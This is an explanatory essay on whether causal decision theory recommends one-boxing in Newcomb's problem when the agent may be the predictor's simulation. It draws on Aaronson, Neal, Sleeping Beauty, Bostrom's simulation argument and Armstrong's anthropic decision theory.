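# Causal decision theory and the possibility of being a simulation: does it lead to evidential or updateless choice?

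## Background: Newcomb's problem, three ways of choosing, and beliefs about where one is

According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Philosophers developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice. According to its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it, whether or not the act causes the outcome. The two theories usually agree, but not about Newcomb's problem. Since the mid-2000s, several writers have suggested that causal decision theorists may have overlooked the possibility that the predictor foresees the choice by simulating the agent. An agent who cannot rule out being that simulation may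 be wrong about what its choice causes.

### Newcomb's problem

Nozick (1969) published the puzzle in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. An agent faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the closed box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

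| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column the lower row is better by $1,000, but that alone doesn't settle the case for taking both boxes, because arguments of this form can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she shouldn't study. She ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely. The probabilities of the columns have to depend on the act, and CDT and EDT differ over what kind of dependence that is.

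Under EDT it is ordinary conditional probability. The agent supposes that it performs the act, revises its beliefs about everything else in the light of that, and takes the average:

EDT value of act A = Σ P(state S, given A) × value of A in S

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. One-boxing then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing has 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. So EDT favours one-boxing by a wide margin, and would still favour it with a much worse predictor.

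Under CDT the agent first lists the ways the world might be in the respects that its act cannot influence, and gives each the probability it has regardless of the act:

CDT value of act A = Σ P(hypothesis K) × value of A if K is true

This is David Lewis's version of the formula. Other versions give the same answer in Newcomb's problem. The hypotheses are "the closed box is full" and "the closed box is empty". If the agent assigns probability p to the box being full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for any p, even if the predictor never errs, because the money is already either in the box or not.

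The best-known argument against CDT is that people who one-box usually end up much richer than people who two-box. Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor has set out to reward irrationality. They can add that a sensible person who expected to meet the predictor would try to become disposed to one-box beforehand, but that this doesn't make one-boxing sensible once the boxes have been filled.

The same conflict arises without a predictor in a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins who know that they think alike. The players are isolated, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A player's own cooperation is strong evidence that the twin cooperates, but it has no effect on what the twin does. EDT therefore favours cooperating, while CDT favours defecting.

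### Choosing the policy that looks best in advance

The reply about dispositions introduces a third standard, the ex ante optimal policy. This is the rule for acting that has the highest expected value when judged before the agent knows which situation it is in. In Newcomb's problem that policy is to one-box, even if the predictor is not very accurate. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor who is right 75% of the time. Judged in advance, one-boxing then has an expected value of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000.

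Policies chosen "in advance" can be evaluated causally or evidentially. A causal evaluation counts only what adopting a policy would bring about, so the answer depends on timing. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, no policy adopted after birth has any causal influence on the prediction, and a causal evaluation still favours two-boxing. They therefore use the evidential version, which counts everything that depends on the policy, causally or not. Below, "updateless" has this evidential meaning unless a causal version is specified.

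In the original problem, EDT recommends the same choice as the ex ante optimal policy, since the agent learns nothing about the closed box before it chooses. The two differ once the agent does learn something. In one variant, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor has put in the million if and only if it forecast that the agent would one-box on seeing the million there. The forecast is conditional because an agent could falsify every unconditional prediction by resolving to one-box exactly when the box is empty. The agent sees the million and must now decide whether to take one box or both.

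EDT now favours taking both boxes, as CDT does. The agent already knows what the second box holds, so its choice is no longer evidence about that. If the box is full, the agent is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. But an agent who reasons this way will rarely see a full box. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) calculates that, with a 99% reliable predictor, its expected winnings are $11,000, compared with $990,010 for an agent who one-boxes when the million is there and takes the $1,000 when it is not.

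Updateless choice means following the policy that was best in advance, even after learning facts that make another act look better. An updateless agent leaves the visible $1,000 behind. Critics find this hard to accept, since the agent knowingly takes the smaller of two sums in front of it, and the case for doing so rests on a possibility (the empty box) that the agent can see is not actual. Both sides agree on how much the policy gains in advance, but they disagree about whether that gain is still a reason to follow it once the agent knows the facts.

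EDT differs from CDT by counting evidential links as well as causal ones, while updateless choice differs by ignoring information that the agent has. MacDermott and colleagues treat these differences as independent, which allows for an updateless version of CDT, in which the agent picks the best policy without using what it has seen but still counts only causal links.

| | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes visible, million present | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
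|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two-box | two-box | defect |
| EDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updateless choice, causal links only | one-box | one-box | defect |
| Updateless choice, all links | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

The third row assumes, as MacDermott and colleagues do, that the prediction is a causal effect of the agent's decision rule. With the DNA predictor, the row's first entry would change. The agent in this row defects against its twin because the twin's behaviour is not an effect of the agent's rule. Agents in three of the four rows one-box in the original problem, so the other two columns are needed to tell which of the three rows an agent is following.

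### Self-locating belief

So far we have assumed that the agent knows it is in front of the boxes, after the prediction. But a person can know every general fact about the world and still be unsure of their own place in it. For example, someone who wakes in the dark may know the day's whole timetable but not what time it is now. Beliefs about where or when one is, or which instance one is, are called self-locating beliefs. An instance is one occurrence of the agent facing the decision, real or simulated.

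Philosophers' standard example of beliefs about where one is comes from *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000). Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and give her a drug in between that erases her memory of the first waking. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

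One answer is 1/2, because she already knew that the coin was fair and that she would wake at least once, so waking has taught her nothing new. The other answer is 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of all wakings would follow heads.

Elga defends 1/3 by comparing three possibilities: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, and Tuesday after tails. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think it was Monday rather than Tuesday, so the two tails possibilities must be equally probable. The researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could toss it after that waking. If she learned that it was Monday, she would be considering a fair coin not yet tossed, and should give heads 1/2. Monday after heads and Monday after tails must therefore also be equally probable, so each of the three possibilities gets 1/3.

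Someone who answers 1/2 has to reject the second step. On that view, her credence on waking is 1/2 in heads and 1/4 in each of the two tails wakings, so when she learns it is Monday she should raise her credence in heads to 2/3, even if the coin has not yet been tossed. The answer 1/3 is also awkward, because her credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 although she has learned nothing that rules out any way the world might be, and she could have foreseen the fall. Elga accepts this and holds that her own position in time becomes relevant to whether the coin lands heads once she wakes, although it was irrelevant before the experiment.

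The two answers generalise into rules for any number of instances. Thirding, which also goes by the name of the self-indication assumption (SIA), weights each possible instance by the expected number of such instances:

credence in being at instance s = expected number of instances at s ÷ expected number of instances in total

In Sleeping Beauty, each of the three wakings has an expected number of 1/2, for a total of 3/2, so thirding gives each a credence of 1/3. Halfing, a form of the self-sampling assumption (SSA), keeps the prior probability of each world that contains at least one instance and divides it among the instances in that world. The names fit only this example. If tails led to nine wakings, thirding would give heads a credence of 1/10, while halfing would still give heads 1/2 and each of the nine tails wakings 1/18. Both rules divide a world's credence evenly among its indistinguishable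 instances, but only thirding gives a world more probability for containing more of them.

The rules also apply to a predictor that sometimes simulates the agent. To get 75% accuracy, Cooper and colleagues suppose that the predictor tosses a coin. On heads it fills the closed box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if and only if the simulated agent one-boxes. There is one instance of the agent after heads and two after tails, one real and one simulated. This is the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, so the agent's credence in being the simulation is 1/3 by thirding and 1/4 by halfing.

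### Two reasons for thinking that one may be a simulation

That example belongs to what may be called the local simulation argument. If the predictor finds out what the agent will choose by running a simulation of it (a prediction run), there are at least two instances of the agent. The simulated one must be unable to tell its situation from the real one, or its choice would be a poor guide to the real choice. The agent therefore cannot be sure that it is the real one. Cooper and colleagues find the idea in work by Scott Aaronson in 2005 and Radford Neal in 2006, among others. The argument matters to CDT because a choice made inside a prediction run causally affects what goes into the closed box, so CDT can lead an agent to one-box if the agent gives enough credence to being in such a run.

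A more general argument needs no predictor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published it in 2003. He assumes that a suitable computer program could have conscious experience, and considers civilisations advanced enough to run "ancestor simulations", detailed simulations of the people who lived before such technology existed. Let f be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that ever reach this ability, g the fraction of those that use it, and N the average number of ancestor simulations that each of the users runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the share of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is

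fgN ÷ (fgN + 1)

Since N could be enormous, the share is close to 1 unless f or g is very small. If one civilisation in a hundred becomes able to run many ancestor simulations, one in a hundred of those does so, and each of these runs a million, then fgN is 100 and about 99% of such people are simulated. Bostrom adds a principle of indifference, which says that someone with no evidence about whether they are simulated should set their credence that they are equal to the share. He concludes that at least one of three things is true: civilisations rarely become able to run many ancestor simulations, those that can rarely do so, or most minds like ours are simulated. He does not claim to know which.

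The rules for self-locating belief also matter here when the simulated share is uncertain. Suppose someone thinks there is one real history and, with equal probability, either no simulated histories or 99, all of the same size. Their credence in being simulated is 49.5% under halfing and about 98% under thirding.

The local argument concerns a single decision and applies only where somebody is predicting the agent. By stipulation, the simulation is run to determine what goes into the box, so the agent can work out what its choice would do if it were in the simulation. Bostrom's argument concerns an agent's whole outlook, including decisions that nobody is trying to predict. It does not specify who the simulators are or what they do with the results, so any consequences for action depend on further assumptions about them.

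An agent that accepts either argument can still choose the act with the best causal effects. It need only revise its beliefs about which instance it is, and hence about what its act affects, so neither argument is an objection to CDT as a rule of choice. Does taking these arguments seriously change what CDT recommends, and if so, does the change lead towards EDT, updateless choice, or neither?

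## How a possible simulation leads causal decision theory to take one box

Newcomb's predictor might scan the agent, build a simulation from the scan, and show the simulated agent two simulated boxes, announcing as usual that it has already made its prediction. In the simulation this announcement is false. The simulated agent chooses, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the real closed box if and only if the simulated agent took one box. The predictor then approaches the real agent, makes the same announcement, which is now true, and lets the agent choose. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post from 2024, and the discussion below it describe this sequence. It involves no backward causation, because the simulated choice comes before the predictor decides whether to fill the box.

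An agent in front of the boxes could be at either point, and what its choice would cause depends on which.

| Where the agent is | What one-boxing causes, compared with two-boxing | Effect on the real payout |
|---|---|---|
| In the prediction run | The predictor fills the closed box | +$1,000,000 |
| In reality | The agent leaves the open box behind | −$1,000 |

Let q be the agent's credence that it is in the prediction run. Then:

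causal advantage of one-boxing = q × $1,000,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000

One-boxing is worth more than two-boxing when q is above 1/1001, or just under 0.1%. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, q is 0.5 and one-boxing is worth $499,500 more, as Cooper and colleagues calculate.

The agent doesn't need to know what the other instance will do. In the 2024 post, it treats the other instance's two choices as equally likely, so one-boxing has an expected value of $750,250 and two-boxing $250,750, again a gap of $499,500. Any other fixed probability would change both values by the same amount, leaving the gap unchanged.

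The threshold is low because the closed box may hold a thousand times as much as the open one. If the prize in the closed box were only $2,000, q would have to exceed 1/3, and how the agent divides its credence among instances would start to matter. The threshold also assumes that each run determines one payout. Suppose a predictor used a single run to fill the boxes of 2,000 identical players. The agent's credence in being the simulated one might then be only 1/2001, below the threshold, but the choice in that run would determine 2,000 payouts, so an agent who cared about all of them would still one-box.

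### Where the argument came from

Several people seem to have thought of this independently. Neal (2006) says in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that he wrote a paper on the idea twenty years earlier and that the journal *Mind* rejected it. Aaronson proposed it as a solution he believed to be new in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, and the blogger Count Iblis posted a version the following month. A mathematics student wrote the 2024 post and learned of these earlier versions only when Neal listed them in a comment.

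Aaronson wanted to take one box while still believing that the future doesn't affect the past. He defined "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, and argued that a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. A predictor who can reliably foresee your choice must therefore be running another copy of you, and you can't know which copy you are.

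Neal started by asking how the predictor could be so accurate, and thought the only plausible method was to measure the participant's brain in great detail and simulate what it would do. On a functionalist view of consciousness, which holds that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, the simulation would be a second conscious being. Neal's wider purpose was to warn against thought experiments with fantastic assumptions. We grant the predictor extraordinary powers and then reason as though the rest of the situation were ordinary. He added that the necessary technology is far beyond us. If the brain depends on quantum effects, such a simulation may never be possible, since nobody can copy a quantum state without disturbing the original.

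Neal also used the idea to answer an argument of Nozick's, in which a friend can see into both boxes. Whatever the friend sees, he would want you to take both, so you should follow the advice you know he would give. Neal replies that if you are in the simulation, the friend may not be there, and that a friend who is there and understands the situation would advise you to take only the closed box. The second half of this reply seems too strong, because a friend who could be sure he was looking at the real boxes would still recommend taking both. Neal's reply works if the friend is as unsure as you are about whether the boxes are real, but then he is no longer the well-informed adviser Nozick had in mind.

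Later writers made broader claims. Jessica Taylor's 2016 version, which Cooper and colleagues list with Aaronson's and Neal's, covers a whole class of problems in which predictors run copies of the agent. She showed that in these problems, the policy that looks best in advance is always one that a causal agent with thirding credences could stick to. In *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, Treutlein (2017) claimed that the possibility of being in a simulation makes decision theories "more updateless", because the agent reasons without yet knowing its exact position in the thought experiment. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and claims that the possibility would make both EDT and CDT updateless. We can't use the original Newcomb's problem to test this claim, because EDT and updateless choice give the same answer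 there.

The 2024 post was more cautious, presenting simulation-aware CDT as an interesting alternative and not as a description of how a pure CDT agent would behave.

### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on five assumptions:

- The predictor arrives at its forecast by running something that faces the choice as the agent does.
- Before choosing, the agent cannot tell whether it is the real instance or the simulated one.
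- The agent gives enough credence to being the simulated one (more than 1/1001, with the usual sums).
- It wants the real agent to get the money, even if it is itself only the simulation.
- Each instance controls only its own act.

Later sections cover what a simulated agent would have to want, how it should divide its credence, and what happens when the predictor runs no simulation. Here we can test the assumption that the agent can't tell which instance it is.

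Treutlein defends it by arguing that a simulation the agent could recognise would be useless for prediction. Suppose that the simulated room is green, the real room is blue, and the agent knows this. A causal agent who cares about the real payout takes one box in the green room, because that leads the predictor to fill the real box, but takes both in the blue room. The predictor therefore wrongly forecasts one-boxing and loses $1,001,000. A predictor with a long record of success against such agents can't have been using simulations that they could recognise. So an agent who knows that the predictor is accurate and uses simulations has good evidence that no sign like the room's colour distinguishes the simulation from reality.

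One of Aaronson's readers hoped to win the $1,001,000 without any difference in colour. He would assume that he was the simulation and take one simulated box, so that the real version of him could take both real ones. Aaronson answered that the real version would reason the same way and also take only one. The reader's plan requires him to act differently in two situations he can't tell apart. Pinching yourself doesn't help, as Aaronson says, because the simulated you does and feels the same.

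Aaronson returned to the subject in a lecture on free will (Aaronson, in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*). Readers asked what the simulated person finds on opening the box, and why the predictor wouldn't end the simulation at that point. One possible answer, from the 2024 post, is that the boxes turn out to be full of static or something similar, and the simulation then stops. The answer doesn't affect the argument, since anything the agent discovers after choosing comes too late to guide the choice.

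A more serious doubt is whether the predictor needs to reproduce much of the agent. Aaronson claimed that predicting the choice is "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it could predict anything else about you. His example is a person whose mind wanders to a summer camp, a counsellor called Andrew and a candy bar, and who takes one box because the letters in the three names add up to an odd number. A predictor who knew nothing about the camp would have to guess. One reader objected that the predictor only has to forecast one choice, which might involve only a small part of the brain, and another that people have limited powers of computation and can't base a decision on just any aspect of their experience. Aaronson then weakened his claim to say that the predictor has to reproduce whatever the choice might be sensitive to, so that a second instance of you exists at least at the moment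 of choosing. This weaker claim is enough for the argument, which requires only that the two instances have the same evidence and reasoning about the boxes.

The argument can also tolerate a predictor that makes mistakes, depending on where they arise. Neal imagines an accurate simulation followed by a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box wrongly. The assistant's errors have nothing to do with who is playing, so no player has reason to expect to beat the game. If the assistant gets it wrong a quarter of the time, one-boxing in the prediction run raises the chance of a full box from 25% to 75%, and the threshold for q rises only to 1/501. Errors inside the simulation weaken the argument more. If the simulation goes wrong whenever a participant thinks of a particular argument, someone who has just thought of it has reason to doubt that the prediction matches their choice.

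A two-boxer may object that the agent in Nozick's problem *knows* that the predictor has already acted, and so can't be in the simulation. But the simulated agent has heard the same announcement and believes it just as firmly, so this conviction can't tell the agent which one it is. The argument also works without lying to the simulated agent. The predictor could tell both instances, "Either this is my test run or I have already acted on one," and the calculation would be the same. The two-boxer can instead stipulate that the agent has further proof that it is real. Then q is zero and CDT recommends taking both boxes, but it becomes harder to explain how a simulation without that proof could have reliably predicted what the agent would do with it.

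### Why the choice is still a causal one

Some readers of the 2024 post thought that it tacitly relied on backward causation, and one objected that a theory which accepts this is no longer called CDT. Neal replied in the comments that we can treat the real and simulated instances as different people making separate decisions, which will probably turn out the same, without seeing their choices as "entangled". Neither person knows which of the two they are, but people are often uncertain in similar, less drastic ways. You might know from family lore that you are descended from someone famous without knowing whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. We also often have to act without knowing whether someone else has already made a decision that our act could otherwise influence. A causal agent handles such cases by weighing the effects its act would have if the other decision is still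 open against those it would have if that decision has already been made.

Neither instance ever affects both the prediction and the payout from the open box. This is easiest to see with an agent who randomises. Say that the simulated instance one-boxes with probability s and the real instance with probability r. The real agent's expected winnings are then:

s × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000

The simulated instance controls only s and the real one controls only r. If both use the same probability p, the expected payoff is p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, the formula Aaronson uses to show that tossing a coin does not avoid the problem. If both instances switch from certain two-boxing to certain one-boxing, the simulated instance's switch adds $1,000,000 and the real one's subtracts $1,000, for a total gain of $999,000. An agent who thinks it equally likely to be either instance therefore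 expects its own act to add half of that, the $499,500 calculated above.

Cooper and colleagues contrast this with proposals by Spohn, by Yudkowsky and Soares, and by others, in which the agent influences both its physical choice and the prediction. Roughly, the agent chooses an abstract fact about what it decides, and both the prediction and the physical act depend on this fact. Some of what Aaronson wrote is closer to these proposals than to Neal's two people. He says that you "lead a double life" inside the predictor's head. When a reader suggested that your freedom consists in choosing which program to run and handing it to the predictor, he agreed enthusiastically. But someone who chooses the program for both instances need not wonder which of them they are, because the choice has the same two effects either way. The argument from CDT needs Neal's description because it depends entirely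 on the agent's uncertainty about its own position.

EDT also recommends one-boxing, but its reason is that one-boxing is evidence of a full box. This reason holds even if the agent is certain that it is the real one, and with a perfect predictor the advantage of one-boxing under EDT is $999,000 for any value of q. Under CDT the advantage shrinks as q falls, and CDT switches to two-boxing once the agent is confident enough that it is not a simulation (q below 1/1001).

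### Predictors who simulate nobody

People who one-box also do better against predictors who simulate nobody. A reader of Aaronson's solution pointed out that if it became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether a person knew and accepted it. Those who did would find the million without ever having been simulated. The same holds for a predictor who works from DNA. If one-boxers do better in all of these cases, simulation looks incidental, and the real reason to one-box should be something the cases share, such as the tendency of the choice and the prediction to match. On this view, a causal agent who one-boxes only when it might be a simulation makes the right choice in those cases, but its reason for doing so is mistaken.

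This is a strong objection to using the argument to justify one-boxing in general. Aaronson could reply that whatever predicts you is you by definition, but then a questionnaire about Newcomb's problem might count as a copy of the person who filled it in. That person would have to take seriously the possibility of being the questionnaire, which is hard to do. Neal replies that anyone who presents the problem as a paradox should at least hint at how the predictor could be so accurate without a simulation or backward causation. That is reasonable when the predictor is almost never wrong. But one-boxers do better on average against any predictor whose accuracy is above 50.05%, and people often forecast each other's choices better than that without simulating anyone in detail.

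A defender of CDT can give a shorter answer. CDT recommends the act with the best effects, and those differ between versions of the problem, so it was never supposed to recommend one-boxing in all of them. The agent's choice may cause the box to be filled if the predictor runs a simulation, but not if the predictor consulted a questionnaire last week. Someone who thinks two-boxing is a mistake in the questionnaire case already disagreed with CDT, and the simulation argument doesn't resolve that disagreement.

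However, an agent often won't know which kind of predictor it faces, and the low threshold then favours taking one box. Suppose the agent thinks that the predictor either ran one accurate simulation of it or used a method its present choice can't affect. Under halfing, the agent's credence in being the simulation is half its credence that the predictor ran one. If the agent cares about the real payout, it should take both boxes only if it is at least 99.8% sure that the predictor ran no simulation. Under thirding, it would have to be at least 99.9% sure.

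## What the simulated agent has to care about

These thresholds apply if the agent values a dollar in the real closed box at a full dollar, even if the agent is the simulation and will never spend it. Only some agents would value it that way. CDT's recommendation therefore depends on what the agent wants as well as on the probability it assigns to being the simulation.

### Three agents in front of the boxes

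Three hypothetical agents follow CDT, and each thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated. The donor wants as much money as possible to reach a certain charity. The loyal agent wants money for itself if it is real, and otherwise for the real person the predictor scanned to make it. The hedonist wants pleasant experiences for whichever instance it is, and values money only for the pleasure it buys. In this example, the simulation stops as soon as the agent has chosen.

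| | Gain from one-boxing if simulated | Gain from one-boxing if real | Expected gain | CDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | +$1,000,000 | −$1,000 | +$499,500 | one-boxing |
| Loyal agent | +$1,000,000 | −$1,000 | +$499,500 | one-boxing |
| Hedonist | $0 | −$1,000 | −$500 | two-boxing |

If the hedonist is in the simulation, one-boxing fills a box that somebody else will open. A higher credence in being simulated therefore doesn't give the hedonist a reason to one-box. Even at a credence of 0.999, the hedonist expects to lose $1 by one-boxing.

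Even if the simulation ran on long enough for the hedonist to enjoy spending the money, it would still do better by taking both boxes if they were already filled, because its choice couldn't alter what was in the closed one. The simulation would have to reward the hedonist for one-boxing, and at a credence of 0.5 the reward would have to be worth more than $1,000 to it. Nothing in Newcomb's problem suggests that the predictor offers such a reward.

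Under EDT, the hedonist should still take one box. If the hedonist is real, which it thinks is 50% likely, one-boxing is evidence that the closed box is full. With a perfect predictor, the hedonist's expected payoff is $500,000 from one-boxing and $500 from two-boxing. So the possibility of being a simulation makes CDT recommend the same choice as EDT for the donor and the loyal agent, but not for the hedonist.

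Most people fall somewhere between the hedonist and the loyal agent. Suppose a simulated agent values a dollar for the real person at some fraction w of a dollar for itself. If its credence in being simulated is 0.5, one-boxing is better when w is more than 1/1000. An agent can therefore be very selfish and still one-box, as long as it cares at least a little about the person it was copied from.

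The donor and the loyal agent can also disagree when the predictor uses a single run to fill the boxes of 2,000 identical players. Suppose the agent's credence in being that run is 1/2001. If all the players would give to the same charity, the donor expects one-boxing to raise about $998,500 more for it than two-boxing would. A loyal agent, who if simulated would care only about the player it was scanned from, expects one-boxing to lose about $500, so it takes both boxes.

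### A predictor that simulates an agent with other goals

A selfish person and an exact copy of that person want different things. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. They describe their preferences in the same words but want different outcomes. Similarly, "money for me" means money for the real person when the real person thinks it, and money for the simulation when the simulation thinks it.

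Participants in online discussions of the simulation argument have pointed out that a predictor could produce this conflict deliberately, by simulating an agent with the same decision procedure but different goals. Suppose one agent wants money for a hospital and the other wants money for an animal shelter. Both know that one of them is real and the other is the prediction run, but neither knows which it is. If the hospital's supporter is the simulation, one-boxing puts $1,000,000 in the other agent's box, and the money goes to the shelter. If it is real, one-boxing costs the hospital $1,000. The supporter's expected gain from one-boxing is −$500, the same as the hedonist's, so under CDT it takes both boxes. The shelter's supporter does too, for the same reason. If the agents know which of them is real, the real one has even less reason to one-box.

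Treutlein's argument from the predictor's good record doesn't help here. The simulated agent in the green room misled the predictor, but these two agents each take both boxes, so the predictor is right. A long record of success against causal agents is therefore no evidence that the predictor copies their goals.

The evidential argument still works after this change. Since the two agents reason in the same way, the hospital's supporter can treat its own one-boxing as evidence that the other agent one-boxes too. If their choices always match, the advantage of one-boxing under EDT is $499,500 for an agent that may be the simulation and the usual $999,000 for one that knows it is real. The argument requires their choices to match despite their different goals, but only slightly more often than chance.

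This objection limits the causal argument in the same way as the possibility that the predictor simulates nobody, and it leaves a causal agent with the same reason for caution. An agent who thinks it equally likely to be real or simulated should take one box unless it is at least 99.9% sure that the predictor gave the simulation other goals.

### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Armstrong studies how agents should choose when they may have copies. He adds a bet to the Sleeping Beauty problem. At each waking, the researchers offer Beauty a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong asks what is the most she should pay for it.

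The answer depends on how she values the results of her different wakings. If she is a total utilitarian, she adds up everyone's gains and losses. At a price of £x, she loses x after heads and gains 2(1 − x) after tails, because she buys the coupon twice. The expected value is

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

so she should buy at any price below £2/3. The same goes for someone devoted to a single cause, who would put all the winnings into it. An average utilitarian who treats her wakings as different people, and counts only them, averages the two gains after tails. For her the expected value is ½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x, and she should pay no more than £1/2.

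Selfish agents are harder to classify. Armstrong considers a case in which a machine creates either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White if a coin lands heads, and both if it lands tails, in identical rooms. A selfish Beauty doesn't care about Snow White when both exist. When only Snow White exists, Beauty doesn't care about Snow White's loss if her selfishness is tied to her own body. But if it is tied to having a certain psychology, she counts the loss as her own, since Snow White is then the only person with that psychology.

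| What Beauty cares about | Value after heads | Value after tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cause, or everyone's total welfare | −x | 2(1 − x) | £2/3 |
| The average welfare of the copies | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |
| Herself, defined by her body | −x or 0, equally likely | 1 − x | £2/3 |
| Herself, defined by her psychology | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |

A bettor who cared only about the coupon in front of her would pay £2/3 if she gave tails the thirder's credence of 2/3, and £1/2 if she gave it the halfer's 1/2. Armstrong derives both prices without using Beauty's credence, from only the probability of the coin toss, Beauty's preferences, and the fact that the copies choose alike.

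He gives several reasons for avoiding anthropic probabilities. Long-run frequencies don't settle which probability is right, because we can count how often Beauty is right per waking or per experiment. Arguments from betting losses don't settle it either, because they assume something about how much each copy values the others' money. Her decisions also don't reveal her credences. A total utilitarian who follows CDT and uses thirding assigns tails a probability of 2/3 and considers one coupon, so she pays up to £2/3. If she follows EDT and uses halfing, she assigns tails 1/2 but counts two purchases after tails, and reaches the same price.

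To get from these preferences to decisions, Armstrong assumes that Beauty can commit her later selves to a policy if they remember the commitment and share her preferences. He also assumes that it makes no difference whether an original Beauty existed to make the commitment. For the selfish cases, he further assumes that agents should choose the same way in any two situations where the copies' choices are linked in the same way and lead to the same payoffs. He concedes that a causal decision theorist could object to this last assumption because it seems to build in evidential reasoning.

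The general theory extends the idea to agents who are not identical. Armstrong calls a restriction on what two agents can jointly choose a "linking", and calls a linking self-confirming if it becomes true when both agents believe it. For example, if two agents in a prisoner's dilemma believe they will choose alike, both cooperate and the belief is true, but if they believe they will choose differently, both defect and the belief is false. An agent following anthropic decision theory adopts self-confirming linkings with any agent willing to do the same, then maximises expected utility assuming those linkings hold. Agents with different goals must also agree on how to divide the gains, and Armstrong leaves this open.

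The theory therefore can't justify one-boxing under CDT, because a causal agent ignores linkings that aren't causal. But it shows that an agent's preferences about its copies can change what it should do while the probabilities stay the same. Neither of Armstrong's selfish agents would help the causal argument, because both instances exist when the predictor runs a simulation, and neither kind of agent then values what happens to the other instance.

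### Whether selfishness survives copying

One response to the hedonist is that its preferences are defective, because an agent who thought about being copied would give them up. Wei Dai, in *Where do selfish values come from?*, describes three ways to build a selfish agent:

- Its utility depends on its own perceptions.
- Its utility depends on the state of the world, and includes a fixed, detailed description of the individual it is to care about.
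- It begins by caring about everyone, and after each observation stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

The first and third designs are unstable, in the sense that the agent would choose to change them. The discussion under the post gives a simple example. An egoist is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist cares about both successors and wants the chooser to give the two units away. After the copying, the chooser is an egoist too and keeps the one unit. The original would therefore want to become a different kind of agent before being copied.

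The second design avoids this, but Wei Dai doubts that it fits human beings, since nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. One reply is that a pointer would be enough, like a number in a computer's memory that gives a position in a file. The number picks out the right data as long as it stays on the same computer, but on another computer it picks out different data. Likewise, "me" may pick out the simulation when the simulation is thinking. So a pointer may explain how ordinary people can be selfish, but it doesn't settle what happens when they are copied.

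According to Wei Dai, an agent of the third kind would want to freeze its present values, whereas a human being might decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake and go back to earlier ones. Someone who went back to the values they had before their first observation would no longer be selfish. Wei Dai leaves open whether we should freeze our values, go back to earlier ones, or stay as we are, so he doesn't conclude that selfishness is irrational. Armstrong thinks selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents who can change their definition of it will have reasons to do so. Others have replied that an agent might value being selfish for its own sake, or want its later selves to be free to follow their own preferences.

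If instability did count against selfish preferences, that would help the simulation argument. A hedonist who expected the predictor to scan it would want its simulated copy to take one box, and therefore to care about the real person. But this gives the hedonist a reason to change its preferences only before the scan. Once it is in front of the boxes, and may already be the simulation, it has no such reason. Defenders of CDT can hardly reject this, since they also say that an agent has this kind of reason to become disposed to one-box only before the scan.

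### Whether the prediction run has to be conscious

The donor doesn't need the simulation to have experiences, because the charity gets the money either way. Neither does the loyal agent. The hedonist does, because a simulation without experiences can't get pleasure from anything the predictor offers.

Consciousness may still matter to what the agent believes. Suppose an agent is certain that it is conscious and that no simulation is. It then gives no credence to being the prediction run, so under CDT it takes both boxes. The program in the prediction run goes through the same steps, including asserting that it is conscious, and also takes both. The predictor is right again, so the agent can't learn from the predictor's record that it has made a mistake.

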